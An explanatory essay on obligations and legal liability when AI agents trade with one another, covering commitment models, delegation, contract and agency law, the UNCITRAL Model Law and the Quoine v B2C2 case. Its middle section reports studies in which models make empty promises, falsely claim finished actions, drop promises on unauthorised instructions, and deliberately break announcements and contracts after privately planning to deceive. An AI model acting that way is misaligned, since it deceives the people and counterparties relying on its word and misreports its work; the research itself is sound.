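# Enforceable obligations and liability for AI agents that deal with one another

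## What does it mean for an AI agent to owe something?

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that takes actions with little step-by-step human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a company's ordering system or a payment account. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) distinguish agents by their ability to act on the world. If a language model writes a travel itinerary, a person still has to read it and buy the tickets, whereas an agent can buy them itself. Software that buys, sells and hires also makes promises to outsiders, and some of those promises are broken. The study of enforceable obligations for AI agents concerns what such a promise means, who must fulfill it or compensate for the failure, and what the other party can get if nobody does.

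Each agent has a developer, who builds it or the model inside it; a deployer, who puts it to use in a business or service; and a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. A large retailer might be all three, but a smaller shop is more likely to rent a purchasing agent from a software firm, which runs it on a model from an AI laboratory. Even the parts of a single agent may have different designers, owners and operators, "none of whom determine their behaviour directly", as Burgess (2026) puts it in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*.

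AI agents with different principals have begun to deal with one another. Companies already let agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, but are still working out how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's trade-press report *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). For *Project Deal*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its San Francisco staff a week-long classified-ads marketplace in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that by October 2026 Anthropic was consulting law firms before launching its own bargaining agents, to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side.

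Computer scientists call this kind of setting an open system. *A commitment-based approach to agent communication* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2004) describes it as one that independently built agents join and leave. Separate ownership is a large part of why obligations matter here. If one firm owns every agent, a dropped task is a bug that the firm can fix. When the agents belong to different firms, one firm's agent can drop a task and cost the other firm money, and the firm that lost money can't rewrite the agent's code.

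### Intention, promise, obligation, liability

In everyday talk, we treat these four as one thing. That does little harm with people, because somebody who promises a delivery by Monday generally means to make it and expects to answer for it if it fails. With software, some of the four can easily be present without the others.

An intention is a state inside the agent. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, break it into a goal, a plan for reaching the goal and a readiness to pursue the plan. Early AI research used "commitment" to mean something similar, an agent's sticking to its own plans. When researchers turned to groups of agents in the 1980s, they tried to define commitments between agents in terms of beliefs and intentions that both sides hold and know each other to hold. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, argues that this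 was a mistake. Suppose Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera only to keep her from accepting a rival offer, and Alessia suspects this. They share no belief that Bianca will deliver the camera, but Alessia can still complain when it doesn't arrive.

A promise is an utterance, and an agent can make one without intending to keep it or even being able to. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that tells a user it will send a reminder tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. Anyone who knows how the operator configured the chatbot can tell, when it makes the promise, that it will not send the reminder.

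An obligation is a relation between two parties, one of whom owes something that the other can claim. A party can owe something without having the goal of providing it. Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline owes every ticket holder a seat, but it cannot have the goal of seating them all. It need not be deceiving anyone, since it may sincerely expect 20 people to miss the flight. This distinction is useful for AI agents because people disagree about whether a language model intends anything at all. We can use an account of obligation based on public messages and observable events without settling that dispute.

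Liability is a duty to pay, or otherwise make good, when someone breaks an obligation. For example, an airline compensates passengers it leaves behind. Someone who promised nothing can also be liable, as when an employer pays for an employee's careless driving. Forgetting a dinner with a friend, however, can break a promise without creating liability. Milosevic and Rabhi assign legal responsibility for AI agents to the people and organisations the agents act for.

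### The parts of a commitment

Formal models concentrate on the obligation. Tang and colleagues, drawing on two decades of earlier work, write a commitment as a list of six items:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

One agent, the debtor, owes another, the creditor, an action once a certain condition holds. The debtor must act within a set time window unless a release ends the obligation.

Much of this goes back to *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999). Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that x (the debtor) owes it to y (the creditor) to bring about p, in the context of a group G. The group is the community whose rules govern the commitment, such as an online marketplace or a whole society, and Singh calls it the "court of appeals" for disputes between debtor and creditor. He judges p by the state of the world, not by anyone's opinion of it, so committing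 to make the sky green is different from committing to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, "the goods have left the warehouse" and "the buyer has a message saying so" are different conditions, and a contract can use either.

Singh connects the definition to Wesley Hohfeld, an American jurist who paired every legal claim with someone else's duty. In the notation, y's claim against x is the same thing as x's commitment to y. Singh treats Hohfeld's "power", the ability to change another person's legal position, as the group's commitment to make the change when the power's holder asks.

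The 1999 model leaves out time for simplicity. *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2003) adds it. In this model, the debtor commits to a statement being true either at some point in an interval or throughout it. A commitment to deliver by Friday is met by delivery at any point before the deadline, while a commitment to hold a price until Friday is violated if the price changes at all. The system marks the statement true or false by the end of the interval, and the mark never changes. The delivery commitment therefore stays violated even if the goods arrive on Saturday, though other formal work allows an obligation to outlast its deadline.

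A purchase shows the life cycle of a commitment. The buyer's agent sends a request, which creates a commitment with the seller as debtor, in a state that Fornara and Colombetti call "unset". Nobody owes anything yet. If the seller refuses, or a time limit on the request passes, the commitment is cancelled. If the seller accepts, the commitment becomes pending and will bind once its conditions, such as payment, are met. It is then active, and it ends as fulfilled or violated. If a condition turns out false, the pending commitment lapses. A promise doesn't need to be accepted, because the debtor makes it, and a promise with no conditions is active at once.

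A proposal combines a request with a promise. The buyer asks for the goods on condition of payment, and promises to pay if the seller accepts. This is roughly what a lawyer would call an offer to buy.

Singh lists six operations on commitments, along with who can perform them:

| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | Typically the debtor, by what it says or by taking on a role |
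| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | Normally the debtor, by making the condition true |
| Cancel | Revokes the commitment | The debtor, within the group's rules on cancelling |
| Release | Lets the debtor off, with neither success nor failure | The creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Puts a new debtor in the old one's place | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Puts a new creditor in the old one's place | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group |

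A debtor cancels a commitment by abandoning it, whereas a creditor releases the debtor by giving up its claim. Singh thinks commitments should in general be revocable, since agents need some freedom to change their plans, and he considers the clauses on revoking a commitment as important as the conditions for satisfying it. But a debtor that can cancel whenever it likes hardly owes anything, so the group's rules have to limit cancellation.

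*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) works out who can release an AI assistant in a workplace chat from a promise. Suppose the assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room. Alice can release it, and so can anyone she names to decide the matter or anyone to whom the operator's policy gives that power. Alice's manager cannot release it on the basis of rank alone.

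### Passing an obligation on

"Delegation" can mean two different arrangements. Under Singh's definition, a new debtor replaces the old one, who then owes nothing. In ordinary subcontracting, the original debtor still owes the work but finds a helper, who owes it to the original debtor. Neither arrangement lets an agent bind another agent that has not agreed. Tang and colleagues cite as a standard result that one agent cannot directly commit another. Burgess goes further in promise theory and denies that anyone can impose an obligation on an autonomous agent.

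Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) built the subcontracting version for current language-model agents in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*. When one agent asks another for help, the system opens a record. The helper owes nothing until it agrees, and then it must do the work and report any change that matters. The delegating agent remains bound by its own promise to whoever gave it the task. It must also monitor the helper, check the evidence of completion before closing the record, and look for a replacement if the helper fails. Helpers can take on their own helpers, forming a chain in which each agent answers to the one before it.

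This method beat other ways of coordinating by up to 18.7 points in task performance, on benchmarks that included tasks where the tools were split among the agents so that they had to delegate. It also gained 10.2 points on a responsibility score, which averages how often agents report failures, how often they change course afterwards, how often the change works, and how much of the task they complete. However, all the agents in a team shared one mission. The records are useful for showing who should have acted, but they don't give anyone a claim for money against another company's helper agent.

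Designers of enterprise software record such transfers more formally. Milosevic and Rabhi apply the Open Distributed Processing enterprise language, an international standard for describing large distributed systems, to mixed groups of AI agents and people. In this language, participants hold records called "deontic tokens". A burden records an obligation, a permit records a permission and an embargo records a prohibition. In Milosevic and Rabhi's design for matching patients to clinical trials, a physician holds the burden of deciding on enrolment, and every AI agent holds an embargo against doing so.

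Participants pass a burden along by a message that the system records, so an auditor can trace it back to an identifiable person or organisation. The token does not transfer the sender's intention, so whoever receives the burden has to form a goal and plan of its own. Legal responsibility does not automatically transfer either, so an AI agent can hold the burden while the organisation behind it remains answerable in law. A chain of tokens is therefore good evidence of who was supposed to do what, but it does not settle who is liable.

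### Where the law comes in

In Singh's notation, the group G can be a legal system, which has real courts of appeal. Three bodies of law are relevant to AI agents that deal with one another.

Contract law is the set of rules courts use to decide which agreements to enforce, what their terms mean, and what a party owes if it breaks one. The usual remedy is enough money to put the other party in roughly the position it would have been in if the agreement had been kept.

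In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai take this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of agency law. An agent who stays within the authority the principal has given, expressly or by implication, can bind the principal in dealings with outsiders. An agent who exceeds that authority may have to pay. For example, a person who was told to spend up to $100 on a courier but spent $150 could owe the extra $50. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as an agent in this legal sense. A program does not consent to anyone's control, and the penalties that discipline human agents do not affect it.

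Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on any agreement, such as carelessly injuring someone. It matters when the person who suffers a loss has no contract with the company whose AI agent caused it.

### A short delivery of sensors

The running example is an invented order for sensors. A retailer's AI agent orders 1,000 sensors at €20 each from a distributor's AI agent, for delivery on 10 June. Under the order's fallback terms, the distributor must deliver any shortfall by 17 June, at 5% off the price of the late units. If it fails to do that, it must pay the retailer's extra cost of buying them elsewhere.

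In the notation above, the distributor's side is the debtor in the main commitment and the retailer's side is the creditor. The action is delivering 1,000 sensors, and the time window closes on 10 June. "Side" is deliberately vague because the debtor could be the AI agent, the company or somebody else, depending on the law.

The distributor's agent does not have the sensors in stock. It orders 600 from supplier E's AI agent and 400 from supplier F's, and pays each supplier €18 a unit when that supplier's agent reports shipment. F's agent reports that it has shipped 400 sensors but sends only 100. The distributor's agent passes the report on to the retailer's agent without checking it.

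Only 700 units ever arrive. The retailer buys the missing 300 elsewhere at €26 each. If it had known of the shortfall on 1 June, it could have bought them for €20 each.

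## How often do current AI agents keep their promises?

Supplier F's agent could have fallen 300 sensors short for different reasons. F may never have had a way to get more than 100. Someone with no right to change the order may have told the agent to hold the rest back. Or the agent may have noticed that the distributor pays based on the shipment report, regardless of what is in the boxes. In 2026, researchers tested AI models for failures like each of these. They found failure rates from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, its tools, its instructions and its incentives. A single figure for the reliability of AI agents would therefore mean very little, and it is more useful to look at what changed the rates.

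### Promises that could never be kept

Tang and colleagues call a promise like the chatbot's reminder for tomorrow an empty commitment, because nothing in the agent's tools or setup can carry it out. In a capability failure, the agent lacks the necessary tool, as when it offers to email a summary but has no email access. In a temporal failure, the agent won't be running at the promised time and can't schedule anything. In an agentive failure, it promises that someone else will act ("A colleague will call you back") but can't pass the request on.

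An agent can also make a promise that it is able to keep and then take no action to keep it. Such a promise is "unanchored". For example, an agent with a reminder tool might say "I'll remind you at 9 am" and never call the tool. The distributor's agent promised 1,000 sensors that it did not have in stock, but the promise was not empty, because the agent could order them from suppliers. The promise would have been unanchored if the agent had accepted the retailer's order and then ordered nothing from the suppliers.

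Tang and colleagues tested five models on 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five setups. One had no tools, and another had a few basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a ticket system for reaching human staff. Four of the models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The fifth was a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

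The small models failed in 45.9% of responses when they had no tools and nothing in the prompt described what the agent could do later. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have already done something in the other 8.7%. Failure rates for the four models ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. The models failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time, the highest rate for any type of request, and on about 19% of requests to watch for an event.

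The 45.9% figure is probably too high. An automatic checker, which combined fixed rules with GPT-6.1 Sol as a judge, labelled the responses, and it sometimes marked a reply as a failure when human annotators read it as an honest refusal or a clarifying question. If we count all such disagreements as non-failures, the rate falls to 31.5%. The rate also depends on the requests. The researchers wrote about half of them from templates because they found no usable examples in two large public chat logs, where people asked for text and hardly ever for later action. On requests adapted from voice-assistant commands, the small models failed 26.2% of the time.

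GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses in the same setup. It usually told the user that it could not do the task, or explained how the user could. It never claimed, in any setup, to have done something it had not done. The model graded its own replies, which may have lowered its failure rate, but this bias seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Tools lowered the small models' failure rate to 14.8% with a scheduler, 23.7% with a ticket system and 28.8% with a memory. But with a scheduler available, they still skipped the tool call for 7.6% of the promises that needed one, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

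Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes on the small models. The simplest adds a few facts to the prompt, such as that the agent runs only when the user writes. The second is an instruction card telling the agent never to promise a later action that it has not scheduled. The third runs the checker on each finished reply and has the model rewrite any reply that fails. Each fix can also make the agent refuse requests that it has the tools to handle. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

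| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruction card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking and rewriting looks like the best of these, although it raised needless refusals by 5 points when the agent had a memory tool. Its practical benefit is also smaller than the measured improvement, because the rewrite removes the promise from the reply but does not set the reminder. The user learns the truth but still has to find another way to remember the rent.

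### Cancellations by the wrong person

An agent that can keep a promise must also know whether the promise still applies. Wei and colleagues tested this with 1,440 scripted workplace chats and report results for the 1,080 not used to tune their prompts. In a typical chat, Alice asks a shared assistant to book a room once a meeting agenda is final, and the assistant promises to do it. Later, somebody tries to cancel. After some unrelated messages, the agenda becomes final, and the assistant either books the room or doesn't.

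The researchers varied who cancelled and how. Only Alice, someone she has named or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise. If a colleague, Bob, says Alice told him she no longer needs the room, his message is only evidence, and the assistant should ask Alice. If he says the room is closed on Friday, the assistant should check whether it is.

An assistant can mistakenly book a room that Alice has cancelled, or drop the booking on Bob's word without asking her. The table shows how often six models made each mistake, first with no policy in the prompt and then with a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel. The last column gives overall accuracy with the policy alone, and then with the policy plus a ledger in which the assistant records its promises. All figures are percentages.

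| Model | Carried out a cancelled promise | Dropped a promise on the wrong person's word | Accuracy, policy → policy and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 62 | 18 → 13 | 44 → 48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 → 43 | 19 → 5 | 59 → 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 → 25 | 61 → 56 | 35 → 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 8 | 64 → 21 | 63 → 73 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 49 | 58 → 24 | 49 → 83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 → 0 | 28 → 1 | 81, ledger not tested |

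The small models' mistakes came mostly from losing track of which promises were still open. Qwen3.5-9B would reply "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then book the room a few messages later, when the agenda became final. A policy can't do much about that, since the model already accepts that Alice may cancel. Wei and colleagues showed the models a running note of each open promise and the person it was owed to. This raised Gemma's rate of carrying out cancelled promises from 53% to 74%, because the note still listed a promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the rate fell to 32%. Letting Gemma reason before it answered cut the rate from 53% to 9%, but reasoning also made the small models more likely to drop a promise on the word of someone who had no right to cancel it.

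Larger models kept track well enough but did what the last person told them. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague cancelled it directly, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average in the table is much lower because it also covers hints and notices from bots, which usually led the model to check with Alice. Wei and colleagues compare this deference to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with whoever is talking to them. A one-paragraph policy gave these models the rule they lacked about whose instructions count.

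Llama's 61% needs a different explanation. It dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, so it was mostly forgetting.

Most of the models also let a third party reinstate a cancelled promise. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs without a policy. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 8%.

The ledger results show why an agent needs both a record and a rule. With the ledger but no policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out only 6% of cancelled promises, down from 67%, and Gemma only 4%. But in 42% to 85% of runs, the models also recorded cancellations from people with no right to cancel, and then acted on them. Gemma's rate of wrongly dropping promises, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%. Adding the policy fixed much of this. All five models tested were more accurate with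 both than with the policy alone, although only GPT-6 Luna's gain was clearly larger than chance variation.

The sensor order could go wrong in the same way. If a warehouse clerk at the retailer tells the distributor's agent to cancel the last 300 units, the agent has to determine whether the clerk has the authority to change the order, which even a perfect record of the message would not show.

### Promises broken for gain

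In the experiments so far, the models gained nothing by failing to keep a promise. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models that could gain by it, using six standard games from economics, each played once in groups of three to five. They told each model in the prompt what it had "publicly announced", what the others had announced, and that its goal was to maximise its payout. The model then chose its real action in private.

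On average, the nine models chose differently from what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. The rate was lowest for Qwen3-30B, at 29.4%, and highest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 68.2%.

Many of these breaches hurt nobody. In one of the games, each player chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. Suppose a model has announced 5 and the lowest effort anyone else has announced is 2. If the model keeps its word, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4. If it drops to 2, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2, and the others' payoffs don't change.

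Breaking a promise is less innocent in the public-goods game. Each player starts with 5 tokens and may put some into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. In a group of three, a player who announces 5 and contributes nothing ends up with 2.5 more tokens than if they had kept the promise, and the other two end up with 2.5 fewer each.

The models distinguished somewhat between these situations, taking an available gain 72.9% of the time when it did not harm the group and 38.4% of the time when it did. In the public-goods game, GPT-5 broke its announcement in 83% of cases and Qwen3-30B in none.

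This is fairly weak evidence about promises, though, because no model broke a promise it had decided to make. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 breaches. For most models, the reasoning behind the majority of breaches showed little or no awareness of breaking an announcement. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the models pursuing the payoff without reflection, but we would expect the same result if the models did not regard a line in the prompt as their own promise.

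*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of repeated games, let the models make their own announcements. Five agents played a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

How often the same model broke its announcements varied widely between games. When all five agents ran on GPT-5.2, they broke 15.3% of their announcements in the effort game and 96.7% in the diner's dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill equally. Across the six games, the rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

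Agents that often broke their word did not always behave badly. In the diner's dilemma, diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. In a group of five, choosing the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so everyone is tempted to order it. If all five do, each nets $2 instead of the $3 they would get from five cheap dishes. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and netted $2. The Llama agents broke their word just as often, in 98.4% of cases, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and netted $2.99 on average.

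The agents' private plans indicate that much of this promise-breaking was deliberate. In the conditions with the most breaches, over 90% of the broken announcements followed a plan in which the agent had written that it would say one thing and do another. A clear exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where someone has to volunteer to take a loss. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaches there, and mostly changed course after the announcements. A written plan may not reflect how a model arrives at its choice, but these plans did predict what the agents did.

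Agents sometimes kept their word more often when a game was repeated. In the diner's dilemma, Claude agents broke all of their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. In the volunteering game, however, the share that GPT-5.2 agents broke rose from 10% to over 30%.

The results for mixed groups matter most for an open market, where agents from different firms meet. In the diner's dilemma, one Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62 each. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it, but they then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned slightly less when it spoke last, even though it had heard everyone else first. The gaps in earnings were much smaller in the other games, where a player who trusts the others does not pass money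 to them so directly.

When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, although neither was earning more than before.

### Breaking a contract

A contract is a more serious promise than an announcement in a game. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the sensor order. It simulates a caterer supplying dishes to a customer over eleven weeks, in which weeks of payment alternate with weeks of production. Ingredient prices vary, and in the harder versions some ingredients spoil or fail to arrive. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

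The models first negotiated contracts with one another and reached agreement in 159 of 162 attempts. About 15% of the contracts left one side worse off than with no deal. Without prompting, the models did not include terms like the sensor order's second deadline and discount, which cover what happens if a delivery falls short.

Sajja and colleagues measured performance separately by giving the models 180 ready-made contracts and a computer-controlled partner that kept its side for as long as the model did. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first, and how many of those breaches Claude Opus 5.5 judged to be deliberate from the models' written reasoning.

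| Model | Broke first as customer | Of these, deliberate | Broke first as supplier | Of these, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 41.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 28.9% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, as customer, typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived and the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. Suppliers had more ways to fail by accident. About two thirds of Gemini's breaches as a supplier came from poor planning, such as running out of ingredients or cash, while Claude's were mostly calculated. In one run, Claude delivered on time until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, and then stopped.

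The figures for deliberate breach are preliminary because one model sorted the breaches in a single pass, and it had to leave out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer for lack of usable reasoning. It is not in doubt that the breaches occurred, and the difficulty of fulfilling the contracts doesn't explain them. The models broke contracts about as often when a careful supplier had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance. A program written to comply whenever possible fell short as a supplier in only 2.8% of games.

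The scenario in which the contract was set also seemed to matter. Sajja and colleagues rewrote one version of the catering game to be about hotel cleaning, with sums a hundred times larger, and about AI hosting, with sums a thousand times larger. They changed nothing else about the game. Across both roles and all types of partner, Claude Opus 5 was the first to break the contract in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of hosting games. This variation is a reason not to apply any of these percentages to a real market.

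### When a breach costs nothing

The contract prompts instructed each model to maximise its profit or its own benefit. The simulation did not allow refunds, renegotiation or complaints from the partner. A person playing a game under those rules might well skip the last payment too, but would not necessarily refuse to pay a real caterer.

Breaches fell a good deal, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when Sajja and colleagues told the models not to break the contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again. The models also earned less, and as suppliers they earned much less than the program that simply complied. A company that wants its agent to keep contracts can probably get it to keep most of them by telling it to, but the company may have a financial reason not to.

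Future business can supply a reason to perform. Sajja and colleagues prove that two parties who expect to deal with each other indefinitely can sustain compliance if each gives the next deal enough weight relative to the present one:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Here δ is that weight, between 0 and 1. T is what a party gains by breaking the contract while the other performs, R is what it gains when both perform, and P is what it gains when both break it. Suppose each sensor costs supplier F €15. F makes a profit of €1,200 (R) if it ships all 400, €5,700 (T) if it collects payment for 400 but ships only 100, and nothing (P) if trade stops. Shipping all 400 is the more profitable choice only if F values the next deal at 79% or more of this one.

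The proof assumes that the other party detects any breach and then never cooperates again. But in the sensor order, the distributor's agent passed on F's shipment report without checking it, so F could reasonably have hoped to keep both the money and the customer.

None of the five experiments put a company's own money at risk or gave the injured party a legal claim. They can show how models behave when only their instructions and the other players' reactions hold them to a promise. They did not test how the same models would behave if their principals had to pay for each breach, or how those principals would then instruct them.

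## Who is bound when an AI agent makes an agreement?

The retailer can have an enforceable contract even if nobody at the retailer or the distributor read the sensor order before the goods were due. Courts have long held people to documents they signed without reading, and legislatures have extended this to agreements between computer programs. A company that uses an AI agent will usually be bound by what the agent agrees to. The law is less clear when the agent agrees to something its user would never have wanted.

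### Agreement without a human reader

Courts decide whether two parties agreed by asking how a reasonable person on the other side would have understood what each said and did. Lawyers call this the objective theory of assent, and under it a party's private thoughts matter much less. For example, a tenant who signs a lease without reading it owes the rent, because the landlord could reasonably take the signature as agreement. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin suggests that agreements between AI agents could be easier to prove than agreements between people, since the agents leave a digital record of their dealings.

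Older machines fit this theory well. The owner of a car park sets the ticket machine's price in advance, and a driver accepts it by paying. An airline may not know what fare its pricing program will quote tomorrow, but it chose the program's rules. The owners of share-trading programs also chose the rules, even when the programs deal with each other at prices neither owner has seen. The theory fits a language model less well, because nobody wrote a rule that produces the price it agrees to. The retailer may have told its agent only to keep sensors in stock at a sensible price. Lauren Scholz, a legal scholar quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, argues that vague instructions do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise.

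Scholz would treat the software as a "constructive agent" of the company. This approach borrows rules from the law of agency without making the software a legal person. Oliver thinks we can do without agency law and instead treat a company that sets up an AI program to make contracts as making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. A court then never has to work out what the program intended or believed. This is simpler, and it stays closer to the objective theory, since an outsider sees only that the company put the agent forward to do business. But it also binds the company to whatever terms the program proposes, so we need another rule for terms that no company would have offered.

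In the United States, the basic rule is in section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. A company therefore cannot deny that a contract exists solely because no human was involved, but it can still argue that there was a mistake or that the messages never amounted to an agreement.

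### Attribution under the UNCITRAL Model Law

Section 14 assumes that we know which agent is whose. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) dealt with that question in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. A model law is a draft statute for countries to copy, and has no force until they do. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with an official guide.

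Article 5 covers much the same ground as section 14. Article 7 adds rules on attribution, which means treating what an AI agent did as the act of a particular person or company. A court would apply it to the sensor order as follows:

1. It would first look for a procedure that the parties had agreed on. The retailer and the distributor might have a framework contract under which only digitally signed orders count. The rules of an online marketplace would also do, if both companies had accepted them.
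2. Without an agreed procedure, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL means the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits.
3. The court could not refuse to attribute an action merely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. It would then turn to other law for the consequences. Attribution settles whose act it was, and other rules settle whether that person has to pay.

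Suppose the distributor rents its sales agent from a software firm. The distributor is still the likely user, because it deployed the agent to sell its sensors and receives the money. It doesn't have to know about each message the agent sent. It may have a claim against the software firm, but the Model Law leaves that to other law.

UNCITRAL rules out attributing an action to the software, which it regards as a tool with no will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the word "decision" in Article 5 so as not to imply that automated systems make decisions. Under Article 10, a company can't escape the consequences of breaking a law or a contract just because it used an automated system.

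Article 8, which countries can leave out, covers unexpected actions. One party cannot rely on what the other party's system did if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the distributor's agent offers sensors at €0.08 instead of €20, any buyer who knows the market would realise the price was a mistake, so the retailer could not hold the distributor to it. If the agent offers them at €17, the retailer could reasonably think it had found a good deal, and the distributor would have to deliver even if it never meant to go below €20.

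Gilbert + Tobin object that reasonableness is an uncertain standard for AI, since "the unexpected is to be expected". If every user should know that language models make mistakes, perhaps no mistake is one the user "could not reasonably have expected", and Article 8 would never help anyone. I think UNCITRAL has a fairly good answer. The test concerns the particular action, and participants in the drafting understood an unexpected action as one that would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. A distributor may know that its agent sometimes makes mistakes and still have no reason to expect it to sell sensors at €0.08.

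These rules have had little effect on national law so far. UNCITRAL's (2026) list of model laws that countries enacted in 2025 does not include this one. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth adopted its own model law in September 2025 to help its members enact UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which makes contracts between automated systems valid but has no equivalent of Article 7 or Article 8. It lets only a natural person dealing with a machine withdraw a typing error, so it would not help a company whose agent made the error. The Act was to take effect only on a date fixed by a later proclamation.

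### A trade at 250 times the market rate

Where Article 8 is not in force, a company that wants to get out of a contract its agent made has to rely on the general law of mistake. The leading case on mistakes in contracts between programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in February 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a program. A technical fault cut the exchange off from outside price data, and B2C2's program used a fallback price its programmer had set in advance. The fault also led to margin calls (demands for more collateral) on other traders' accounts, and programs began trading for those accounts at the best price available on the exchange, which was B2C2's fallback price. That price was about 250 times as favourable to B2C2 as the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades when it discovered them, and B2C2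 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were never binding because of unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract when one side is mistaken and the other side knows it. According to the law firm Clifford Chance in *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020), the mistake had to concern a fundamental term of the contract. Quoine also had to show that B2C2 knew, or at least ought to have known, that the other traders wrongly believed they were dealing at close to market prices.

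But no one at B2C2 had been watching. Quoine wanted the court to treat the programs like human agents, who would have noticed the absurd price, and to attribute that knowledge to their users. Four of the five judges refused. The programs were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input, and had no minds of their own. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known.

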